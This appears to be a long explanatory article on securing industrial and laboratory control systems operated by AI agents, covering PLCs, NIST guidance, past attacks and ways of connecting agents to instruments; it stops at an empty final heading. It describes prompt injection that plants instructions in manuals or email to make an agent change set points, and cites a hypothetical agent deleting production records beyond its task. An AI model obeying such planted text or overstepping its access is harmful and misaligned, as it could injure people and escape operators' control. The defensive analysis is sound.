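# Security of laboratory and industrial control systems operated by AI agents

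## Control equipment, laboratory instruments and AI agents

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that measures and moves physical things. It includes the controllers on a factory line, the pumps and valves of a waterworks, the heating system of an office block and the robots that pipette liquids in a laboratory. Engineers have long protected this equipment against breakdowns and mistakes, and more recently against intruders. Some of it now takes commands from AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. If an agent makes a mistake or someone tricks it, it can damage machinery or injure people.

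The usual definition of OT comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. These systems and devices detect a physical change or directly cause one. Earlier editions covered only industrial control systems. The 2023 edition also covers building automation, transport, electronic door locks and equipment that only takes measurements. NIST is revising the guide again, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) lists AI among the technologies on which the next edition would offer new or expanded guidance.

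### One control loop

In a hypothetical example, a chemical reaction in a heated vessel, called a reactor, should run at 60 °C and must never exceed 80 °C. The heater can raise the temperature by 2 °C per minute. A vent valve can release pressure, and a person standing nearby can halt the equipment with an emergency stop.

A thermometer in the vessel acts as the sensor and sends its reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the set point (the desired value, here 60 °C), calculates how much heat to apply, and sends a command to the actuator, the device that acts on the process (here, the heater). The contents warm or cool, the thermometer measures the change, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result feeds back into the next command. In an open loop, the heater would run at a fixed setting whatever the temperature, and in manual mode,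 a person would make every adjustment. Such loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, according to Stouffer and colleagues.

The controller is very often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs one control program over and over. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes each pass, or scan, as input, computation and output. The PLC reads the sensor values, runs its program using those values, its stored state and the operator's settings, and writes new commands to the actuators. If the program recalculates the heater command on every scan, the next scan will overwrite any value that someone writes there by hand. An operator who wants a warmer reactor therefore changes the set point and lets the PLC control the heater.

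Other computers on the network can read and write a PLC's variables, but manufacturers address those variables differently. Zhou and colleagues point out that one manufacturer's PLC may list the command for a pump under a readable name, while another's keeps it in a register identified only by number. Someone new to the system can't tell from the number that the register controls a pump.

### Supervision, interlocks and safety systems

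Operators rarely deal with a PLC directly. They use a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that displays the state of the process and accepts set points and other commands. Engineers write the control program on a separate computer, the engineering workstation, and load it into the PLC from there. Access to that workstation therefore poses a greater risk than access to most operator screens, because it lets a person replace the program that runs the heater as well as change set points and other values.

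Operators of equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline, railway or electricity grid, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. It gathers readings from many controllers into one control centre and sends commands back. The centre might poll its field sites every 5 seconds or every 60, and the local PLCs keep controlling the equipment on their own between polls. A database called a historian stores past readings.

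None of this prevents a bad command. An interlock is meant to do that. It is a fixed rule, in hardware or controller logic, that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. On the reactor, an interlock could keep the heater off unless the thermometer reads below 80 °C. This would fail if the thermometer stuck at 60 °C, because the interlock would then allow heating indefinitely.

Hazardous plants therefore add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. Stouffer and colleagues say these systems are used mainly in chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants. Traditionally the safety system was not connected to the ordinary controls, so that a failure in one could not disable the other. Some newer products combine the two and let them exchange information, which is convenient for operators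 but reduces their separation.

A safe state is a condition in which equipment can remain without causing harm, and it is not always "off". The reactor's heater should clearly be off, but the safe position for its vent valve depends on what is in the vessel, because an open vent relieves pressure but may also release toxic vapour.

This equipment is usually mapped with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant into levels from the physical process up to the business office. In guidance written with seven partner agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, use the model to show where AI is or might be used.

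| Level | What belongs there | In the reactor example | Established or potential uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, heater, vent valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or help keep a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line (HMI, SCADA) | The operator's screen | Early warning of equipment trouble |
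| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The historian with past temperatures | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office computers | Language models and agents that analyse data or improve workflows |

### Why a laboratory counts

An automated biology laboratory might contain a liquid handler (a robot that moves measured volumes between containers), a plate reader (an instrument that measures the contents of many small wells at once), a robotic arm that carries plates between them, and a computer that schedules the work. The plate reader is a sensor, the handler and the arm are actuators, and the scheduling computer acts as the controller.

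In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the experiments. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent selects an experiment, the instruments carry it out, and the agent uses the measurements to select the next one. This cycle runs more slowly than the control loops inside the instruments. For example, the agent may choose a temperature for tomorrow's run, and a small controller inside the instrument then holds that temperature second by second.

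Scientific equipment can be as dangerous as factory machinery. A telescope that swings round without warning, for example, can crush a person. *Findings of the 2022 Trusted CI Study* (Adams, Gunter et al., 2022) examines large research facilities funded by the US National Science Foundation and classifies telescope motors, ship's winches and custom-built instruments as operational technology (OT).

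Commercial laboratory machines come with safeguards, and *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) mentions enclosed liquid handlers, interlocks and controlled-atmosphere enclosures. These mostly keep people away from hazardous substances and do little to check whether an experiment makes sense. *AEGIS* (2026) emphasises that a liquid handler runs whatever program it receives, with no representation of what the test is for. If a step fails silently, it produces bad data, which the software then uses to choose later experiments.

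Connecting instruments creates further problems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that five instruments may need five software interfaces and custom code to join them. It also warns that operations permitted individually can form an unsafe sequence. For example, a robotic arm may be allowed to reach into an enclosure and the pipetting head inside may be allowed to move, but the two could still collide.

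Laboratories have traditionally relied on people to catch such problems. A trained chemist recognises the early signs of a runaway reaction and intervenes. *Safe-SDL* (2026) argues that an autonomous laboratory must have that knowledge built into its design because the chemist may not be in the room. *Chemist Eye* (2025) points out that the people present may be engineers or computer scientists without the same background in chemical safety.

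Adams and colleagues found that the large facilities took safety engineering extremely seriously, and most had a dedicated safety specialist. But to the team's knowledge, nobody in these organisations would have called themselves an expert in OT security. Small university groups probably lack a safety engineer more often, though the evidence for this is older and less direct. The National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014) reported that determining who is responsible for safety is often much harder in academic research than in industry.

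### Priorities, and why old equipment stays in service

Security specialists try to protect confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping systems working). Office staff tend to put confidentiality and integrity first, and can tolerate a short outage. In operational technology (OT), integrity and availability usually come before confidentiality, and safety comes before everything. Stouffer and colleagues write that any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

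For example, the owner may lose money if a thief copies the reactor's temperature records, but someone may be hurt if the PLC stops responding while the heater is on. Ordinary office security measures can make matters worse. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible on a payroll computer, but a lockout on an HMI during an alarm keeps the operator from the controls. Restarting a machine is also difficult when the process runs continuously, and plants often schedule outages days or weeks ahead.

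Updating software is difficult for the same reasons. Both the vendor and the owner need to test an update before installation, which may require an outage, and some systems then need formal revalidation. Stouffer and colleagues give OT components a typical life of 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. In the research facilities that Adams and colleagues studied, the figure was 15 to 30 years. Manufacturers often issued security updates only for newer models, and some had gone out of business, so projects ran equipment for decades with known weaknesses that they could not patch.

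UW–Madison's *Accommodations for EOL'd Operating Systems* describes how one chemistry department handles older instruments whose control software or drivers often fail on newer operating systems. Until it can afford to replace the instruments, the department keeps their computers on a restricted network, where they can reach a file server and a few supporting services but not the general internet. Older versions of Windows could not use the encrypted file transfers that the department otherwise requires, so it created an unencrypted folder that only the instrument computers can reach.

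The number of laboratory machines running unsupported software keeps growing. Microsoft ended regular security updates for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. The University of Toronto's *Windows 10 End of Life* (2025) told researchers to look for Windows 10, particularly on laboratory instruments, and then to upgrade each affected machine, pay for extended updates as a temporary measure, or isolate it.

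*The Trusted CI Operational Technology Procurement Matrix* (Peisert, 2025), a talk to operators of research ships, lists default passwords, passwords built permanently into products, and missing logs as problems besides age. Peisert suggests asking vendors whether their network devices can receive security patches. In one of his sample replies, the vendor says no and adds that it fired its programming staff after making the product.

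### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reacts to the results. A tool is a function provided by the agent's software, such as "read the reactor temperature" or "change the set point". The model only outputs the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. An ordinary program, which Zhou and colleagues call the runner, checks the request, executes it and returns the result to the model. The model then chooses its next action based on everything it has received so far, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on its run.

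This resembles a PLC's scan, but a PLC always computes the same output from the same inputs, stored state and program, and does so on a predictable schedule. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same request can produce different answers. CISA and ASD's ACSC also caution that AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing of control work. An agent is therefore better suited to choosing set points and procedures than to switching a heater on and off.

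A correctly written command can still be unsafe, a problem *Safe-SDL* calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". A request to set the reactor to 90 °C is as well formed as a request for 60 °C, and telling the safe request from the unsafe one requires knowing the reactor's temperature limit.

Many agents find and call external tools through a common protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program that controls an instrument can publish a list of its functions with a description of each, and any agent that supports MCP can read the list and call the functions. Developers no longer have to write separate code to connect each agent to each instrument.

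Prompt injection means placing text in material that an AI model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, with no dependable barrier between them. An attacker could add a sentence to an instrument manual telling the reader to raise the set point, and an agent that consulted the manual might do so. Conventional controllers have no close equivalent of this weakness. A false temperature reading can cause a PLC to overheat a vessel, but it does not change the PLC's program.

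### Analysis, advice and command

How much harm an AI model's error can do depends on what lies between its output and the equipment. A plant can export readings from its control network for a model elsewhere to search for patterns. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect language models to be used mostly in this way, at the business levels of the Purdue model. If data can flow only outwards, neither a wrong answer nor an injected instruction can reach the PLC by that route. Managers may still act on a bad analysis, and an intruder who steals the collected data can use it to plan a more precise attack.

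When AI advises an operator, it might recommend lowering the reactor's set point, but a person decides whether to enter the change and so acts as the safeguard. The agencies worry about how reliable this safeguard is in practice, because models can produce plausible falsehoods, and operators who rely too heavily on models may fail to notice problems the model missed and lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

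An agent that issues commands removes the need for a person at that step, as already happens in chemistry. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) describes a language-model agent that read the documentation of a cloud laboratory, a central facility that runs experiments submitted as code, and learned its scripting language. The agent then carried out cross-coupling reactions, a standard way of joining two molecules, from start to finish. Chen and colleagues favour having the model propose actions and separate software check and execute them. Without such checks, problems can spread quickly, and the agencies note that they may escalate before operators notice them.

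For security purposes, whether software advises or issues commands depends on what it is able to do, regardless of its instructions. Suppose the reactor's owner tells an assistant only to make recommendations but gives it an account that can also change the set point. That assistant counts as an agent that issues commands, because a mistake or an injected instruction is enough to make it use the account.

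## How control networks are protected, and what NIST recommends

Engineers designed many industrial protocols for networks on which every machine belonged to the plant. Modbus is one of the oldest and is still widely used. A Modbus message that changes a setting contains a device address, a code for the operation, a register number and a new value. Nothing in it proves who sent it. An error-detecting code shows whether electrical noise garbled the message, but any sender can calculate that code. If the PLC on the hypothetical reactor receives a well-formed message that changes the set point from 60 °C to 90 °C, it makes the change whether the message came from the operator's HMI or from a laptop that a visitor plugged into the same network.

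Some protocols now have secure versions that let the receiving device check the sender's identity. Most OT networks still operate without authentication (proof of identity) or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US departments and agencies. Plants often leave the secure versions switched off to simplify integration or keep older equipment working.

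Isolation used to make up for much of this weakness. Stouffer and colleagues describe how plants' equipment became far less isolated when they adopted ordinary computers and network protocols to share data with business systems and allow remote access. Wireless links also let someone nearby reach a network without touching the equipment.

### Stuxnet, Triton and the attacks of 2026

Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant was isolated from outside networks, but Stuxnet got in, probably on USB drives. It infected the computers that engineers used to program Siemens PLCs, added its own code to the PLCs' programs and hid that code from anyone who read the programs back. The altered PLCs then varied the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

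In 2017, attackers targeted the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware known as Triton or Trisis. They gained access to a workstation that could program the safety controllers and used the manufacturer's protocol to send the controllers new code. A key switch on the controllers could have blocked the change, but someone had left it in the position that allows programming. The attack was discovered because some controllers detected a fault, apparently caused by the attackers' code, and shut the plant down. If the code had worked, the plant could have kept running without its last automatic protection.

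The attackers in the most recent campaign appear to have needed less skill. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that seven US agencies issued on 7 April and expanded on 22 July, reports that a group the agencies link to Iran had disrupted PLCs at water, energy and local government organisations since at least March. The group connected to the internet-reachable PLCs from rented servers, using the manufacturers' own programming software. It copied the project files, which hold a PLC's program and settings, then changed or deleted parts of the logic and altered what the HMI and SCADA screens displayed.

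At one site, the attackers loaded a file that kept the logic for running the equipment but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The FBI and CISA also found that changes had disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could become unsafe without warning to its operators. Some victims lost money or had to interrupt operations. The agencies say the advisory does not concern a new vulnerability in the products. An earlier campaign, which began in November 2023, had compromised at least 75 devices from another manufacturer.

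An interlock written into a PLC's program protects a reactor only as long as nobody can replace the program. If the rule that turns the heater off at 80 °C exists only there, an attacker can remove it by loading a new project file. A separate safety system is harder to defeat, though attackers have reached one using the Triton malware. A mechanical cut-out that disconnects the heater can't be disabled by loading a new file, because it has no program.

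### Deciding what needs protection

Stouffer and colleagues wrote the main US guidance on control system security, NIST Special Publication 800-82, now in its third revision. They warn against using it purely as a checklist and ask each organisation to start from its own risks. The organisation first frames the risk by deciding which harms matter, how much risk it will accept and how it will estimate likelihood. It then assesses particular threats, chooses a response to each, and keeps monitoring for changes that would alter the assessment.

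To compare harms, the guide offers example definitions of low, moderate and high impact, which organisations can adjust. Some of them are:

| Type of harm | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on site | First aid or a recordable injury | Major injury or a lost workday | Death |
| Environment | Small, contained release below reportable limits | Citation by a local agency | Citation by a regional agency, or lasting damage over a large area |
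| Outage at several sites | Partial, restored within an hour | Restored after more than an hour | Restored after a day or more |
| Cost | Under 5% of revenue | Over 5% of revenue | Over 25% of revenue |

A system can rate low in some of these categories and high in another. A small university reactor might cost little to replace and affect nobody outside the building, but its owner should treat it as a high-impact system if it could release enough toxic vapour to kill a person beside it.

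Stouffer and colleagues rate likelihood by combining the chance that a threat occurs with the chance that it does harm if it occurs. Suppose the reactor's owner rates the chance of a false command as high. If only the PLC limits the heater, the chance that such a command does harm may also be high, and the overall rating in the guide's matrix is then high. A mechanical cut-out at 80 °C might reduce the chance of harm to low, which would make the overall rating moderate. Stouffer and colleagues ask assessors to count such non-digital equipment, including pressure relief valves, analogue gauges and hand-operated valves. Some of it works only if a person reaches it in time, which may take longer at a remote site.

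Plants that handle hazardous materials already analyse what could go wrong, and Stouffer and colleagues suggest adding cyber attacks to that analysis. This can change its conclusions, because an attacker can cause two faults at once that an engineer may expect to coincide only rarely, such as a heater stuck on and a thermometer stuck at 60 °C. Stuxnet similarly changed the centrifuges' speed and hid the change from the operators.

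The owner can then accept, avoid, reduce, share or transfer a risk. Leaving the reactor's PLC off the network avoids the risk of remote commands, but also prevents the owner from controlling the reactor remotely. Most of the guide covers ways to reduce risks that owners are unwilling to avoid.

### Adapting office security controls

US federal agencies select security measures, called controls, from a general catalogue, NIST Special Publication 800-53. Many of these controls belong to baselines, the starting sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Stouffer and colleagues adapt these baselines to operational technology in an appendix called the OT overlay, adding some controls, removing others and explaining how to apply the rest. Organisations outside the federal government may use the overlay voluntarily.

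Many OT systems cannot support some controls as written. The owner may then use a compensating control, an alternative that gives comparable protection. According to the guide, the owner should record why the original control would not work, how the substitute protects the system and what risk remains.

Account lockout is one of the controls the overlay tailors. The catalogue calls for a limit on failed logons, but a jammed heater could take the reactor vessel from 60 °C to 80 °C in ten minutes, and a 15-minute lockout on the HMI would last longer than that. The overlay keeps the control at all three impact levels but applies the limit only where continuous operation does not depend on the account or machine, such as on administrator accounts and engineering workstations. For an operator's screen, Stouffer and colleagues suggest recording every failed attempt and alerting security staff when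 there are too many. An intruder at the screen can then keep guessing passwords until someone responds, which makes it more important to lock the control room.

At every impact level, the overlay adds the ability to disconnect or disable remote access, and at the moderate and high levels it also adds authentication of remote commands. Disconnecting should not disturb the process, so if the reactor receives its set points from a remote scheduling program, the PLC needs a safe value to hold when the connection ends. Operators also need training in how to disconnect, since they may have to do it quickly.

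Device identification is the control that most closely addresses the weakness in Modbus. The general catalogue requires it only for moderate- and high-impact systems, but the overlay extends it to low-impact ones. Stouffer and colleagues acknowledge, however, that OT devices may be unable to identify one another. Physical security can substitute when the devices are close together. For example, the reactor's owner could lock the PLC, the HMI and the cable between them in one enclosure so that a visitor cannot plug in a laptop. Remote connections may need extra hardware.

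The overlay is less strict than the general catalogue in a few places. High-impact systems normally need penetration tests, in which an independent team of specialists tries to break in. The overlay doesn't require the team to be independent, because an organisation may be unable to find outsiders who can test OT safely. It still recommends an independent team where one is available, and suggests testing a replica or waiting for a planned outage.

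NIST began work on a fourth revision of the guide on 22 January 2026 and took comments until 23 February. It proposed publishing the overlay as a separate document and moving the lists of threats, incidents, organisations and tools to web pages that it could update more often. It also asked which material in the current edition was outdated.

### Dividing the network

Stouffer and colleagues recommend defence in depth, which means layering protections so that the failure of one does not expose the whole process. They sort the protections into security management and physical, network, hardware and software security, and advise organisations to settle the management layer first because its decisions shape the others. The guide includes example architectures for SCADA networks, distributed control systems (which coordinate many controllers at one site) and similar systems with internet-connected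 sensors.

Dividing the network, or segmentation, is central to such designs. In a plant organised by the Purdue model, a firewall lets machines communicate only with those at adjacent levels, so an office computer at level 4 cannot contact the reactor's PLC at level 1. Designers place a buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the office and control networks. The historian can send a copy of the reactor's temperatures to a server there, and managers can read the copy without connecting to the control network. Stouffer and colleagues found that plants vary widely in how they treat outbound connections, and they recommend considering rules as strict as those for inbound ones.

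Segmentation stops much malicious software from spreading beyond the office network. It does little against an intruder who has already reached a machine in the same segment as the PLC, because traffic between the two doesn't pass through the boundary firewall. Segmentation can also fail through carelessness, and CISA points to misconfigured virtual networks (separate networks that share the same cables and switches), rules that allow too much, and supposedly isolated systems that staff have connected to something else. USB drives bypass the firewall, so CISA recommends strict control of removable media.

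ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards from the International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission, lets designers divide a plant more flexibly than Purdue levels do. Designers group equipment with the same security needs into a zone and define each permitted path between zones as a conduit. The reactor's PLC and HMI might form one zone and its safety system another, with a conduit that carries only status readings between them. Designers can define zones according to hazard, so two reactors at the same Purdue level can have different protection.

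The standards also define security levels based on the kind of attacker a zone should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated methods and specific knowledge of control systems, and level 4 covers those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation. Designers set a target level for each zone and compare it with the level achieved.

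Security levels differ from NIST's impact levels, which measure how bad the consequences would be. A reactor that could kill someone has a high impact level even if the likely attack is crude. An attacker's identity is also a poor guide to the method. The group behind the 2026 attacks probably had state backing, but it got into exposed PLCs with software that any of the manufacturers' customers could obtain.

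### One-way gateways and allowlists

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is hardware that passes data in only one direction. If the owner installs one between levels 2 and 3, the reactor's temperatures can flow up to the historian but no command can flow down. A firewall depends on correct rules, which someone can change by mistake, while a data diode has no return path to open. It therefore protects the PLC even if an attacker controls every computer above the gateway.

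An attacker can still reach the control network without going through the gateway, for example through a technician's infected laptop. The gateway also does not keep outgoing data secret once they have left the network. Its main drawback is that nobody can adjust the reactor, install an update or answer an alarm through it. Plants that need remote control have to choose another measure or add a second connection, which then needs its own protection.

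Application allowlisting works on individual computers. The owner lists the programs that may run and blocks all others. Stouffer and colleagues consider this practical for OT because the set of programs changes little. An allowlist on the HMI would stop an unfamiliar program from starting even if no antivirus company had ever seen it.

Allowlisting would not stop someone from misusing an approved program, and a valid command from that program looks much the same whoever sends it. The attackers of 2026 ran legitimate programming software on their own servers, but an intruder on an engineering workstation would find the same software already installed and approved. CISA warns that this technique, known as living off the land, is especially effective where protocols lack authentication.

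### Remote access, monitoring and changes

Manufacturers and maintenance firms often need to connect to equipment remotely. CISA strongly recommends routing all such connections through a jump host, a closely protected computer in the buffer network that is the only entry point. A technician logs on with multifactor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), and the jump host then opens a connection to the reactor's workstation. The owner can limit access to an agreed maintenance period and record the session. These controls work even if the PLC has no passwords.

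A jump host keeps out people who lack an account, but it does not prevent the misuse of accounts. Once the technician's connection reaches the control network, the PLC will execute harmful commands as well as useful ones. CISA notes that internal network monitoring typically does not detect abuse of remote access until the malicious commands begin.

Monitoring equipment usually receives a copy of the traffic from a network switch and sends nothing itself, so it cannot interrupt a controller. Active scanning, which finds devices by sending them messages, is common on office networks but can knock an older industrial device offline. Passive monitoring also suits control networks because their traffic is regular. If the HMI normally reads the temperature every second and changes the set point twice a day, a hundred changes in an hour will stand out.

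CISA describes two ways to detect trouble in this traffic. The first is a statistical baseline, which records normal behaviour and flags departures from it. The recording has to cover every mode of operation, including start-up and cleaning, and the baseline may still miss a harmful command that resembles routine traffic. The second is a specification, in which engineers define valid behaviour in advance, for example that the set point should stay between 20 °C and 75 °C. It catches only violations of the rules the engineers thought to include.

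Neither method stops a command by itself. Intrusion prevention systems can block suspicious traffic automatically, but blocking a legitimate command may disrupt the process, so Stouffer and colleagues suggest that some organisations place them higher up in the network, for instance at the buffer network. They also caution that passive monitoring may not capture every modification. For example, a technician who modifies a PLC from a directly connected laptop may send no traffic across the monitored part of the network.

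Change management covers changes that authorised people want to make. In the process CISA recommends, engineers, safety staff, operators and maintenance staff review a proposal before a manager approves it, and someone makes a full backup immediately before and after the change. A control engineer might propose raising the reactor's alarm from 75 °C to 79 °C to avoid nuisance alarms. The safety reviewer could point out that, with the temperature rising at 2 °C per minute, the operator would then have 30 seconds instead of two and a half minutes to respond before the reactor reaches its limit.

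The process also produces a record of what should be running, which helps staff find unapproved changes. The FBI and its partners advise owners to compare the program on each PLC with a known good copy, and to check backups too, since a backup made after an attack may contain the attacker's logic. They also recommend leaving the physical key switch in the run position except during updates, which prevents anyone from replacing the program remotely. The owner should check the program before turning the key, because the switch will otherwise lock a malicious one in place. Process settings can still be changed in the run position, because the operator needs to be able to adjust the reactor's set point from the HMI. An intruder may therefore be able to change it too.

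### What the zero-trust guide adds

In a conventional network, a machine inside the boundary often has broad access just because it is inside. Under zero trust, the system checks each request according to who is making it and in what circumstances, and its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. Stouffer and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that some equipment, such as PLCs and HMIs, might not support zero trust. They suggested applying it to compatible devices, which are typically at Purdue levels 3 to 5 and in the buffer network. CISA's April 2026 guide also rejects applying office methods wholesale to OT, but it gives more detail on how to adapt them.

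CISA's guide gives signing messages priority over encrypting them. A digital signature lets the PLC check who sent a set point and whether anyone altered it, while leaving the message readable. Encryption also hides the message, but it can add delay, and the operator may lose contact with the reactor if a certificate expires. With signatures alone, CISA explains, operations can continue after a certificate expires. For equipment that supports neither, the guide suggests gateways that wrap the old protocol in a secure connection. This protects messages between the gateways, but the link from the last gateway to the PLC still has no authentication.

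CISA also recommends controlling access at a finer level than the whole machine. Some systems can set read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. The reactor's owner could then let a scheduling program read the temperature and write the set point, but not write the alarm limit. This would limit what an attacker could do with a stolen account, though the attacker could still choose a bad set point.

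The guide advises organisations never to directly connect the identity systems of the office and control networks. Many companies keep staff accounts in a central directory, and intruders who steal credentials from it can use them on any system that relies on the directory. CISA cites Volt Typhoon, a campaign that US agencies attribute to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, as an example. If the control network has its own directory, a stolen office password will not work on the reactor's workstation unless staff have reused it.

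CISA says operators must be able to access control systems in an emergency. It suggests documented procedures and, where necessary, "break-glass" accounts, which work for a limited time and leave a detailed record. Each zone should also be able to keep its essential functions running without outside networks. Someone should still be able to turn off the heater if an identity server fails. CISA supports this advice with engineering reasoning and known attacks, but gives no data on how much each measure reduces incidents, so owners have little help deciding which to pay for first.

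### Applying the measures in a laboratory

In a hypothetical laboratory, a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robotic arm are each attached to a computer from their manufacturer. The manufacturers do not allow the laboratory to update these computers or install anything on them. A fourth computer schedules the work. Everyone uses the same account on the instruments, and it stays logged in all day so that people can walk up and start a run.

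The laboratory can put all four computers in their own zone and let each instrument computer accept connections only from the scheduler. Results can go to a file server in a buffer network, where researchers collect them. UW–Madison's chemistry department does something similar for its older instruments. Malicious software on a researcher's office computer then has no direct route to the liquid handler. The scheduler becomes the main risk, because anyone who controls it controls every instrument. A USB drive can also still carry an infected file to any instrument computer.

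Allowlisting would suit instrument computers that run the same few programs for years, but the manufacturers' restrictions may rule it out. CISA notes that warranties often forbid owners to add security software unless the owners raise the matter when they buy the instrument. Until the laboratory replaces its instruments, it can put a firewall in front of each computer and a passive monitor on the network. The monitor will probably produce more false alarms than it would in a factory, because a research laboratory changes its experiments often.

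A firewall cannot show who started a run under a shared login. For people in the room, the overlay accepts physical access controls and logging instead of individual logons. The laboratory could fit a badge reader to the door and keep its records with the instruments' logs. But if three people were inside when someone started a damaging run, the badge records would not show who started it. For remote users, the overlay requires individual authentication before they can use a shared account. A service engineer from the manufacturer would log on to a jump host under their own name, during an agreed period, and only then use the shared account on the liquid handler.

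The overlay also lets a locked room count as one of the two factors in multifactor authentication, provided nobody can reach the system remotely. If a laboratory relied on this rule and later connected its instruments to a remote scheduler, the room would no longer count, even if nothing on the instruments had changed.

Change management needs the most adaptation for laboratories. A factory may run one control program for years, while a laboratory may write a new protocol for its liquid handler every day, and a review board cannot examine every one. A workable compromise would be to review what seldom changes, such as drivers, arm speed limits and maximum temperatures, and let researchers write any protocol within those limits. This works only if the instruments enforce the limits, and not all of them can.

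### Where an AI agent breaks the assumptions

These measures developed around programs that do the same thing every time and people who know the equipment. Authentication is useful partly because an identified person has training, a job to lose and some sense of when an instruction looks wrong. If an agent sends the reactor a set point of 90 °C with a valid signature, the signature shows that the command came from the agent's account, but not whether the agent misread a document, followed an instruction planted by an attacker, or had a good reason.

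Operators can put the software that runs an agent on an allowlist, but they cannot list in advance what the agent will choose to do with its tools. This unpredictability also makes monitoring harder. If an agent tries a new sequence of temperatures each day, a statistical baseline is hard to establish, so security staff may have to tolerate many false alarms or widen the definition of normal until it includes harmful commands. A specification with fixed limits works better because a setting outside them, such as 90 °C, is out of range regardless of who requests it.

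Many procedures also assume that a person enters each command. An operator who changes a reactor's temperature set point can watch the temperature respond before changing it again. An agent could make dozens of changes in that time, perhaps to several reactors at once, and someone alerted after the first change may still be reading the alert when the agent makes the last. A review board that meets weekly cannot examine each change, but it can decide beforehand which settings the agent may change and by how much.

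The assumption about the network path is the hardest to preserve. Designers draw zones and conduits around the connections they know about. An agent, however, may read email and manuals on the business network and then send a command to the control network. Text from an outsider can then influence the heater even though every connection complies with the firewall's rules. Protocols such as MCP, which let an agent discover new tools while it is running, make the possible routes harder to list in advance. A one-way gateway between the agent and the reactor would block the harmful command, but also every legitimate set point. An owner who wants the agent to control the reactor therefore needs a way to tell which commands are safe to allow.

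## How an AI agent is connected to equipment

The way an agent is connected to equipment determines which points its commands pass through, and the owner can check commands only at those points. An agent can operate the manufacturer's software on a screen, act inside a session that a person has already opened, write code for the device's programming interface, or call functions on a separate tool server. One laboratory may need several of these routes. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review by the technology firm noze, describes a set-up at Carnegie Mellon University with a robotic arm that takes its jobs from files in a folder, a liquid handler that accepts only Windows scripts, and a plate reader that works only through its on-screen controls.

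### Working the manufacturer's screen

If an instrument has no programming interface, an agent can use the instrument's software as a person would. A helper program sends the model a screenshot. The model returns a mouse position or keystrokes, and the helper passes them to the computer.

The model's clicks are hard to check before they reach the computer, because a click's position alone does not show what the click will do. A checking program would have to interpret the screen to recognise that a click would raise the reactor's set point. The screen can also change after the helper takes the picture. If a warning box opens between the picture and the click, the click may land on its OK button.

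Usually the only access check is the login to the computer or to the manufacturer's program, and even that is missing where a shared account stays logged in all day. The program still enforces its built-in limits, such as the maximum temperature a user can enter. The instrument receives ordinary commands from its software, and these commands don't show whether a person or an agent used the mouse.

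### Acting inside a person's session

An agent can also reach equipment that no one planned to connect it to. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* describes engineers who install an assistant on a laptop to write reports or analyse logs. If the laptop also has an open connection to a SCADA screen or a remote access portal, the assistant can use that connection.

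In this case, every identity check takes place before the agent acts. Once the engineer has logged on, the agent sends everything under the engineer's name. The PLC and the logs have no separate record of the agent, so if it changes the set point, the records will show the engineer's name.

The article is an opinion piece with hypothetical examples, and it gives no figures on how often this happens. In one example, an engineer asks an agent to make a laptop run faster, and the agent deletes files from a network drive that appear unused but are archived production records. But programs normally run with the rights of whoever starts them, so a plant that has never approved an AI agent may still have one that can reach its controllers.

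### Writing code for the device

Many instruments have a programming interface, a set of functions that other software can call. An agent can write a program that uses these functions, run it and read the output. A call such as "set temperature, 70" is much easier to check than a mouse click, but a program may contain hundreds of calls, some of which run only under certain conditions. The program may also open its own network connection and bypass a check that the owner placed elsewhere.

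Some interfaces require a password or key, and others accept commands from any program that can reach them. The Carnegie Mellon arm takes its jobs from a folder, so access depends largely on who can write to that folder. A job file from an agent would look the same as one from a researcher.

Code can keep running after the agent has finished. A person can read the program before it runs, and it will follow the same rules each time. But if conditions change during a run, the program will respond only in the ways its author anticipated.

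Writing separate code for every device also takes a lot of work. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory in Berkeley, whose software runs 28 devices of 16 types through hand-written adapters. If five agents each needed their own connector to each of 20 instruments, developers would write 100 connectors. With a common protocol, they would write about 25, one for each agent and one for each instrument.

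### Calling a tool server

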